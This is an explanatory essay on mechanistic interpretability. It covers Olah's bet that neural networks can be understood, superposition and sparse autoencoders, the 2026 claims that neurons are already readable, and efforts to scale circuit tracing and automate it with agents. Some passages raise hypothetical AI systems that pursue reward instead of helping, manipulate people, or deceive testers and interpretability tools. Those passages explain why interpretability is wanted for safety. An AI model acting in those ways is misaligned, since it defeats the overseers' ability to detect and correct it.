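# The bet that large neural networks can be understood

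## What Olah bet on, and why the outcome varies so much

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Its designers fix the layout, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the output is good. This works very well, but the designers can test the finished network on as many inputs as they like and still not know what procedure it follows.

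Chris Olah began working on this problem around 2014 at Google Brain. He continued as head of OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, and then at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. He made his case at length in a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He thought that people could take networks apart piece by piece, that this approach had a fair chance of working on the largest models, and that success would make AI safer. Anthropic, which then had 17 people, was in his words "making a big bet on interpretability".

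### Reading a network like a compiled program

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, a unit that takes in numbers from earlier units and passes on a single number, its activation. The weight between two neurons sets how strongly one affects the other. In the image networks that Olah studied first, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by its weight and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if positive, and zero otherwise. So a positive weight excites the next neuron and a negative weight inhibits it.

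A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together compute something.

Olah likes to compare interpreting a neural network with reverse engineering compiled software. A programmer writes readable source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long run of machine instructions that people can barely read. Reverse engineers work back from the binary to something legible. Olah (2023) pointed out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network never had any source code, because training goes straight from an objective to the weights. He aims to produce the missing source code.

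When a neural network is compared to a computer program, the neurons are the variables and the weights are the instructions that act on them. A reader can't interpret the statement y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight of 0.7 between two neurons is meaningless until somebody has worked out what both neurons detect. That is why Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a 2022 note, called finding interpretable neurons arguably the central task. The work is worthwhile because a program is a finite description of what happens over a practically endless range of inputs, which no amount of testing can cover.

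One example of such a reading is the circuit for recognising dogs' heads that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In*. They found it in InceptionV1, an image classifier that has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. The circuit has two mirrored pathways across three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each layer of a pathway builds a better detector from the one before. Positive weights carry the signal forward within a pathway, and negative weights suppress the other pathway.

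In an invented example, a detector for left-facing dog heads receives 0.9 from its own pathway, with a weight of 2, and 0.3 from the right-facing pathway, with a weight of −1. It passes on 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. If the right-facing pathway had also sent 0.9, the detector would have passed on only 0.9. The inhibition sharpens the contrast between the two directions, in effect using the fact that a dog's head faces one way or the other.

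After the mirrored layers, the two pathways join. Neurons in the next layer have positive weights from both and respond to a dog's head whichever way it points. The weights also encode position. A neuron that detects a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck, and where the pathways join, the weights align the two orientations so that the snouts fall in the same place.

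Training could easily have produced a cruder detector that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The circuit doesn't explain everything, since Olah and colleagues also found more direct routes by which parts of a head influence the later detectors. But people can check their account of it, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights.

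### Three claims in one bet

The 2021 bet bundles together three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

One of Olah's bets was that neural networks have parts people can understand. His strict test of understanding was to set the weights of a small chunk of the network to zero, write new ones by hand based on his understanding of the algorithm, and see whether the result did what the original did. He and his colleagues had managed this for small pieces of image models.

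Another claim is that the method scales. Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He had several ideas for scaling the method, but scaling was still the thing he was "most scared of".

The last claim is that this understanding makes AI safer. Tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Olah worried about a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason, for example because it pursues reward rather than trying to help. Such a system might behave differently when its circumstances change, and a person who could read its algorithm would see the problem beforehand.

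Olah had some evidence that looking inside a neural network reveals things nobody was looking for. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, his team had found neurons for pregnancy, parenthood and mental health, which could be a basis for kinds of discrimination that few people check for. But in 2021 he had no compelling case in which such a finding had helped improve a system, a lack that the researcher Stephen Casper strongly criticized in 2023.

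When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked which sceptical arguments troubled him, Olah named scaling but said he was "greater than 50% optimistic". He added that he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic" about it. Wiblin noted a selection effect, since someone who thought the plan was bad would be unlikely to lead it.

The figure is loose, because it came up in an answer about scaling and Olah did not say what would count as success. It is a fairly modest estimate if it covers only scaling, but a bold one if it covers the whole chain of three claims. If the three are equally likely, each given the ones before it, then each needs nearly an 80% chance for all three to have a 50% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51).

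Olah's own worries also changed over time. By February 2023 he was more optimistic about scaling than about superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. Superposition threatens the claim about understandable parts, and if researchers can't isolate the parts, they have little to scale.

### How much understanding would be enough

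In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah also described what interpretability could contribute in progressively worse worlds. In the best world, people completely understand a transformative AI system, one powerful enough to remake society, and can be confident that nothing inside it is lying to or manipulating them. They might also learn new things about the world by studying what the system has learned.

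Failing that, researchers might understand only the parts of a model that matter most for safety. They could examine its social reasoning and tell whether it is being manipulative right now, without being able to explain the rest of the model.

If the tools can't do even that, they might still catch some problems with some probability. Olah called this a mulligan, the golfer's term for a second try at a bad shot, because the developer can throw the flawed system away and train another. If nobody can trust the tools on the final, most powerful system, the problems they uncover in weaker ones still give society a sense of how common such problems are. Olah thought people would coordinate far more readily around a concrete example of an unsafe system than around an abstract argument.

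The best outcome is far better than the next best because of the kind of assurance people want. Olah would most like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do some particular bad thing, in any situation it could be in. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that no feature in the model takes part in deliberately doing it. One unexplained part of the network is enough to undo the guarantee, so understanding 95% of a model provides less than 95% of the assurance.

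Wiblin raised the related worry that people who expect AI to become superhuman very quickly, so that a single miss could be catastrophic, will take little comfort in tools that catch 80% of the problems. Olah replied that he still aspired to catch all of them, and that early evidence of danger is worth having unless progress is extremely fast. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that, as he understood Olah's position, the second try helps only as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

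Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has seen the payoff as less lopsided. He argued in 2025 that it is not all-or-nothing, because every advance improves the ability to look inside models and diagnose what is wrong with them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which is much less than complete understanding and closer to Olah's mulligan.

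### The arithmetic of a long shot

A bet like this is high-variance, meaning its possible results differ widely. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate the consequences.

| Outcome | Chance | Value | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full understanding of a transformative system | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Understanding of the slices that matter for safety | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| Some problems caught, or society better informed about the risk | 35% | 5 | 1.75 |
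| Nothing useful | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The mean is 16.75, the median is 5, and the standard deviation is about 29. About 60% of the mean comes from the outcome with a 10% chance. On these figures, "greater than 50% optimistic" is true if catching a few problems counts as success (70%), but not if success means at least understanding the important slices (35%).

The mean also depends heavily on the probability of full understanding, which is the hardest number to estimate. Moving five percentage points from full understanding to nothing useful lowers the mean to 11.75, and I doubt anybody can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance here.

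If Amodei is right that partial understanding is worth a lot, the mean depends less on full understanding. Raising the two middle values to 40 and 15 makes the mean 25.25, and only 40% of that comes from full understanding.

The original gamble delivers 16.75 on average, more than a safe project certain to deliver 10. But in 65 cases out of 100 the gamble delivers 5 or nothing, which is worse than the safe project. A funder who backs many projects can accept that risk. A researcher usually makes only one such bet, and shares its outcome with every colleague on the same agenda. Most people who make such a bet will therefore be disappointed even when they were right to make it, so their disappointment is only weak evidence that the bet was a mistake.

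Olah allowed for the chance that he was wrong by favoring a portfolio of many research agendas, in the hope that one would succeed, with nobody relying on any single one. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes the same approach, with mechanistic interpretability as one of several research directions alongside work on supervising and evaluating models. If seven agendas each have the odds in the table, with a 10% chance of the best outcome, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one achieves its best outcome is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

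That result depends heavily on the agendas being independent. If all seven succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for one agenda alone.

Running out of time could make many research agendas fail together. Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems equal to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. An early arrival would cut short every slow research programme at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and each agenda otherwise has a 20% chance of its best outcome. Each agenda then has a 10% chance overall. With seven agendas, the chance that at least one reaches its best outcome is about 40%, compared with 52% if their outcomes were independent, and adding more agendas can't raise it above 50%.

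Interpretability arguably fails in different circumstances from some of its rivals. Behavioural tests are weakest against a model that deceives its testers; Amodei likens them to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking. Reading a model's internals does not depend on honest answers, so it could work where those tests fail. But the tools would have to work on a model that is trying to fool them, and Hubinger's account of the second try leaves out that case.

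## Whether a network's parts can be understood

Nobody can read a model's internals unless those internals contain parts that mean something to people. Around 2020, the best evidence of such parts came from image classifiers.

### Early evidence from image models

Olah and his colleagues kept finding the same features in networks that different teams had designed and trained separately. Curve detectors, which respond to an arc at a particular angle, turned up in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, four classifiers with quite different layouts. The same four networks also had detectors for the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one. The hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks is called universality. If it's true, researchers can apply much of what they learn from one network to the next instead of starting again with every model. The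 examples were few and came from early layers, which detect simple shapes, so they are weak evidence about the abstract features that matter most for safety.

Curve detectors also passed Olah's strict test of understanding. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, and several colleagues worked out how the circuit builds curves from short line segments. Roughly, a curve detector has positive weights from segments that lie along its arc and negative weights from segments that cut across it. The team then wrote weights by hand on that principle, and the resulting detectors responded to curves much as the learned ones did.

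### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Deeper in InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Polysemanticity seemed worse in language models. In a small one that Anthropic researchers studied in 2023, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make the weights ambiguous. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later one could mean that cats are evidence for what the later neuron detects, or that cars are.

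The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose a network has to represent cats, cars and telephones with only two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative. It can give each of the three its own pattern across both neurons.

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Telephone | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron reads off a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern, adding the results, and setting a negative total to zero. A picture of a car produces the activations −0.5 and 0.87. The readout for "car" is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while "cat" and "telephone" both come to −0.5 and are set to zero. The network has stored three features in two neurons without error.

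Features interfere with each other when they occur together. A picture with a cat and a car produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both readouts fall to 0.5. With all three objects present, the patterns cancel out and the later neurons receive nothing. So the scheme is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of them contain more than one, and the extra feature is worth an occasional inaccurate readout. But neither neuron means anything by itself, and neuron A responds to all three objects.

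*The Story So Far*, a sketch of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has each pair of neurons stand for a different concept. In this scheme, the number of concepts grows much faster than the number of neurons, since ten thousand neurons contain almost 50 million pairs.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the hidden patterns. It takes in a list of activations, x, and assigns a strength of zero or more to each entry in a long list of candidate features. It then multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds them up to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the patterns and the rule for assigning strengths so as to minimise

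(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths).

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second, the sparsity penalty, rewards using few features. In the example, describing the activations for a car neuron by neuron takes a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A feature with the car's own pattern describes the same activations at a strength of 1, so its penalty is lower. Raising λ makes descriptions shorter and reconstructions worse.

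An autoencoder's reconstruction of a language model's activations evidently leaves out a lot that the model uses to predict text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations at a single layer with a good autoencoder's reconstruction. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

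Researchers accepted these losses and applied the method to much larger models because the neurons themselves looked hopeless to interpret. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and tested how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

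### The canonical examples, read again

Cammarata had started that OpenAI project and helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. By October 2026 he was at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the field had misread its main examples and that researchers can study neurons directly, without untangling them first. He presented this as a working hypothesis.

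On the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, lists pointed fox faces, jets of flame and fireboat spray among the things that activate it. Round things push its activation in the negative direction. The V shape is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers pictures that contain neither.

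The original mistake came partly from the tools. To see what a neuron detects, researchers had a program adjust an image to maximize the neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training pictures include many cats and dogs, and the program tended to produce whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team constrained the program to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what lowers the activation.

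Later findings also count against the main published example of superposition in a real circuit. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a car feature that seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and symmetrically, which helps the network recognise both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

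He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that engineers had since devised to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones drew coarser distinctions but did not combine unrelated things. For example, a smaller version has one neuron for cars in general, while a larger version has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

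In a harsher test, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that the ten neurons stayed readable and that one of them did the work of ten separate curve detectors. But this is arguably a weak test of superposition, because curves appear all over most photographs and superposition helps only with features that rarely occur together.

Language models are the more important case. Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". They estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share with one main job, because a neuron that detects V shapes at one pole and circles at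 the other counts as two poles with one job each rather than one neuron with two jobs.

In what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, a neuron's function branches into related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, knowing one of a neuron's functions tells a researcher almost nothing about the others, but functions that developed through steps like these have a history that a researcher can trace.

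With enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story told afterwards is weak evidence. Watching the links form in order during training is much stronger evidence. Cammarata did some of this with the original, messy InceptionV1, where he followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw their responses spread to related things.

### Two studies of language models

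Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), on November 10, 2026. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

They first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Bushnaq's complaint about autoencoders partly applies here too, because in a strong model a small rise in loss can erase the gains from a good deal of training.

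To study what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later parts of the network use its output. They grouped these circuits into "modes" and used random directions as baselines. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and another model tried to use the descriptions:

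- It could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.
- It could simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When these replaced the real ones, they repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be repaired at all.

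The 95% is the least impressive of these numbers, because a neuron's passages are easy to tell from random text. Someone who knows only that a neuron has to do with Colorado will rarely confuse the two. The 73% comes from a harder test, in which the description has to stand in for the neuron inside the working model.

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They concentrated on what neurons contribute to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes them fire. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. A neuron's contribution to this total is always the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. So if the list mixes two unrelated concepts, the neuron adds both whenever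 it fires.

Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" when it fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like a classic polysemantic neuron when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

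They also examined two other reasons for giving up on neurons. One was that the same concept seemed to take a different form in each layer. But when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. The other was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This turned out to be true, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand them.

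These results depend on the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words by estimating how small changes in that activity would affect the output. The estimate is an average over many positions in many texts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy values from some positions corrupt it. Because the J-lens translates activity into words, it may also miss concepts that have no word.

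### What the critics dispute

The scores depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a neuron does one job or several. Cammarata concedes this, and gives the example of a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one job or several is a matter of taste, and the answer depends on how weak an activation a researcher is willing to count. When he looked more closely at smaller samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards any single score as a rough guide, and included one mainly because early readers felt lost without it. The 2023 and 2026 figures also come from different models and measures, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show how much cleaner networks have become.

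Goodfire's sparsity result is weaker in a wider test. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger models have many more neurons. The number rose in all four families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though only 1.4-fold in one.

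Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when all its neurons are counted. One expert in each layer is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it out. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction therefore has a great many neurons to read, though none of this shows that they are unreadable.

The choice of texts may matter as much as the choice of threshold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that researchers want interpretability mainly for situations nobody foresaw, and asked whether the descriptions stay accurate on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. The post suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

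Several established researchers were unimpressed by the essay, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

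Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. Olah compares a network to a computer program, with neurons as the variables and weights as the instructions. Cammarata's audit suggests that most of the variables can be given sensible names, but a programmer who knows what every variable stands for still has to work out what the program does with them. Predicting when a neuron fires takes much less understanding than rewriting its circuit by hand, as Cammarata and his colleagues once did for curves.

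Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, and expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If that is right, Cammarata's neurons could be clean even though the residual stream, which carries information between them, is compressed.

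Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it also has a commercial interest in models turning out to be interpretable. Anthropic's study is a partial check on this, although Anthropic made the same bet in 2021. The models in these studies are open, so outsiders can repeat the work, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next.

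## Whether the method scales to frontier models

Even if most neurons can be given sensible names, a large language model has a great many of them, connected by far more weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights. When Olah spoke to 80,000 Hours, the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000, so GPT-3 has about 3.5 million times as many.

Olah already had one result that narrowed the gap. An image network's curve detectors for different orientations are rotated copies of one another, with weights that rotate to match. Understanding one copy is enough to understand them all, which made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler. If the same reduction applied throughout GPT-3, the gap would still be a factor of 70,000. That assumption is generous, because language has no obvious counterpart to rotating an image.

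### The routes Olah proposed

The rotated copies are an example of a motif, a pattern of connections that recurs across a network. Olah hoped that other motifs would also let researchers understand many circuits at once. He expected features to become clearer as models improved, because a weak model mixes up things that a stronger one can distinguish. He also saw hints of larger structures, comparable to the tissues of a body. With a map of these structures, a researcher worried about manipulation could study the part of a model that handles social reasoning and skip the part that recognises fruit.

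If the stakes were high enough, society could also pay for many more human auditors. Olah liked automation least of the options, though he called it a good fallback. He preferred people to understand things themselves, and he worried that combining immature ideas about alignment with immature ideas about circuits would create too many points of failure.

The hope that larger models would have crisper features has held up fairly well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a larger share of features that respond to the same concept in any language than a smaller, less capable model does. One such feature can replace several that each handle a single language. But crisper features help less when there are many more of them to interpret, as in the larger Gemma 3 models.

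The large workforce imagined for auditing models has not appeared. Olah could imagine 1,000 people doing this work, and Wiblin suggested 10,000 or even 100,000. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from Goodfire, gave a best guess of fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide.

GPT-3 could be divided into 3.5 million pieces, each the size of the curve circuit. If one person could understand a piece in a week, which is an invented figure, a thousand people would need about 67 years to understand them all. With the 50-fold reduction from symmetry, they would need 70 weeks, which a rich company could afford.

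A week per piece is probably optimistic, and the total excludes the time needed to fit the pieces together. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the parts they had identified accounted for less of the model's performance. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites this as evidence that the approach is impractical for large models.

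### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, eight months after publishing results for a one-layer model, Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million candidate features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

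Many of the features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. Another was active for computer code that adds numbers, even when the code called another function to do it. When the researchers turned this feature up while Claude was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. So the feature affects how the model computes its answer, rather than just being active at the time.

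Coverage was much less impressive. Claude could name every London borough, but the 2026 reissue of *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training text were more likely to be missing. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with about a billion working features, and the largest one had only about 12 million. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding every feature in every layer would have taken much more computing power than training Claude.

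If the neuron studies of 2026 are right, researchers may be able to avoid much of this cost because neurons are already part of the model, though researchers would still have to interpret them.

### Tracing one answer

To find out what a model does with its features, researchers have to trace how the features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes from a single prompt to its next word.

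They first train a stand-in for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict what the neurons in that layer and later ones will add to it. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers then build the graph as follows:

1. They record the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed.
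2. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, they add an error term, so that the totals match the original model exactly.
3. They multiply each feature's activation by its weight to a later feature. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and the contributions simply add up.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.
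5. They group features with related meanings by hand, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and turned on California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because swapping the state features should not produce that answer in a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

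The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they think it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For one short prompt, a trained person could often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two. They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a capable commercial system but Anthropic's lightweight model rather than its largest.

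Some of the failures come from the way the graph is built. Its attention patterns are fixed, so it can't show why the model attends to one thing rather than another. For example, when Claude correctly picked 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer back to the letter of that option but didn't show how the model had identified the right date.

Error terms have no explanation either. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software, and it refused. They couldn't trace the refusal to its origin because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. The graph also shows only active features. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question that are on by default, and a familiar name switches them off. A graph of a confident wrong answer would omit those features,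 even though the model gave that answer partly because they were off.

A more basic limitation is that each graph covers one prompt. In Olah's comparison with compiled software, a graph is closer to a log of one run than to the missing source code. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts and used them to explain how a model adds small numbers, but in general, interference between features made those connections harder to read.

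The graphs did contain motifs. The two routes from Dallas to Austin, one direct and one through Texas, form a pattern that biologists also find in living cells. But recognising this pattern saves much less work than recognising the rotated curve detectors did, because a reader still has to find out what each feature stands for. Researchers assembled the groups in the diagrams by hand for a single prompt, so the groups do not yet amount to a map of the model's larger structures. The most consistent finding was that the model's mechanisms are complex. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a faithful account of them apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

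### Having AI agents do the analysis

Automation has since advanced more than the other routes Olah considered, though he liked it least. Language models can now form a hypothesis about part of a network, write code to test it, and revise it when the test fails. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used agents to test competing explanations of a feature on specially chosen prompts. On Google's Gemma 2 models, the resulting explanations were better than those a model writes in one attempt.

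Circuits are harder to explain than single features because an agent has to explain how the parts work together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small networks. Each network implements a known program, such as one for counting or sorting, so the agents' explanations can be compared with a correct answer. The agents received the location of the circuit and had to work out what each component did and what the whole circuit was for.

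The best agent assigned 79% of the components to the right one of five categories, but always guessing the most common category would score 44%, because 72 of the 163 components belong to it. When agents described what a component does in their own words, the best score was only 0.59 out of 1. They did better at working out the purpose of the whole circuit, with a top score of 83%.

The stronger agents usually had sensible hypotheses and more often made mistakes when testing them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This weakness is encouraging because later models will probably write more reliable code.

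The networks were tiny, and their circuits averaged about two components. Khan and colleagues also tried a natural circuit, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight of its ten components correctly, but human researchers had already located the circuit and published an analysis of it, and an agent may remember such an analysis from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes several problems with grading agents by whether they reproduce published findings. It proposes a measure based on how similarly components function, which doesn't require human answers to compare against.

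Agents could do much more auditing than people can, because a company can run a million copies of an agent far more easily than it can hire a thousand specialists. But if the agents' explanations are often wrong, someone has to check them, and people can't check millions by hand.

### Whether a short enough description exists

Even a perfect agent would have to report its findings to a person, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a person could understand them. They claim that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Scientists generally study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual air molecules.

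Olah would agree with some of this, since his "tissues" were also a higher-level description, but he wanted to be able to check claims about large structures against the circuits beneath them. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a trait such as honesty. It then strengthens or weakens those patterns without first explaining the mechanism.

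Skeptics point out that people can't explain many of their own decisions. A driver choosing a parking spot may be swayed by many small factors without being able to name any of them. An AI of similar complexity might likewise have no reasoning that anyone could lay out in steps. The comparison is a bit unfair to interpretability, because a researcher can record and alter every activation in a model, while the driver can't look at their own neurons. But a complete record might still contain thousands of small influences and nothing that sums them up.

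Their central premise is that an advanced model is far larger than an explanation of it should be. The model's weights take up terabytes, but they think an explanation should ideally fit in a person's short-term memory, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

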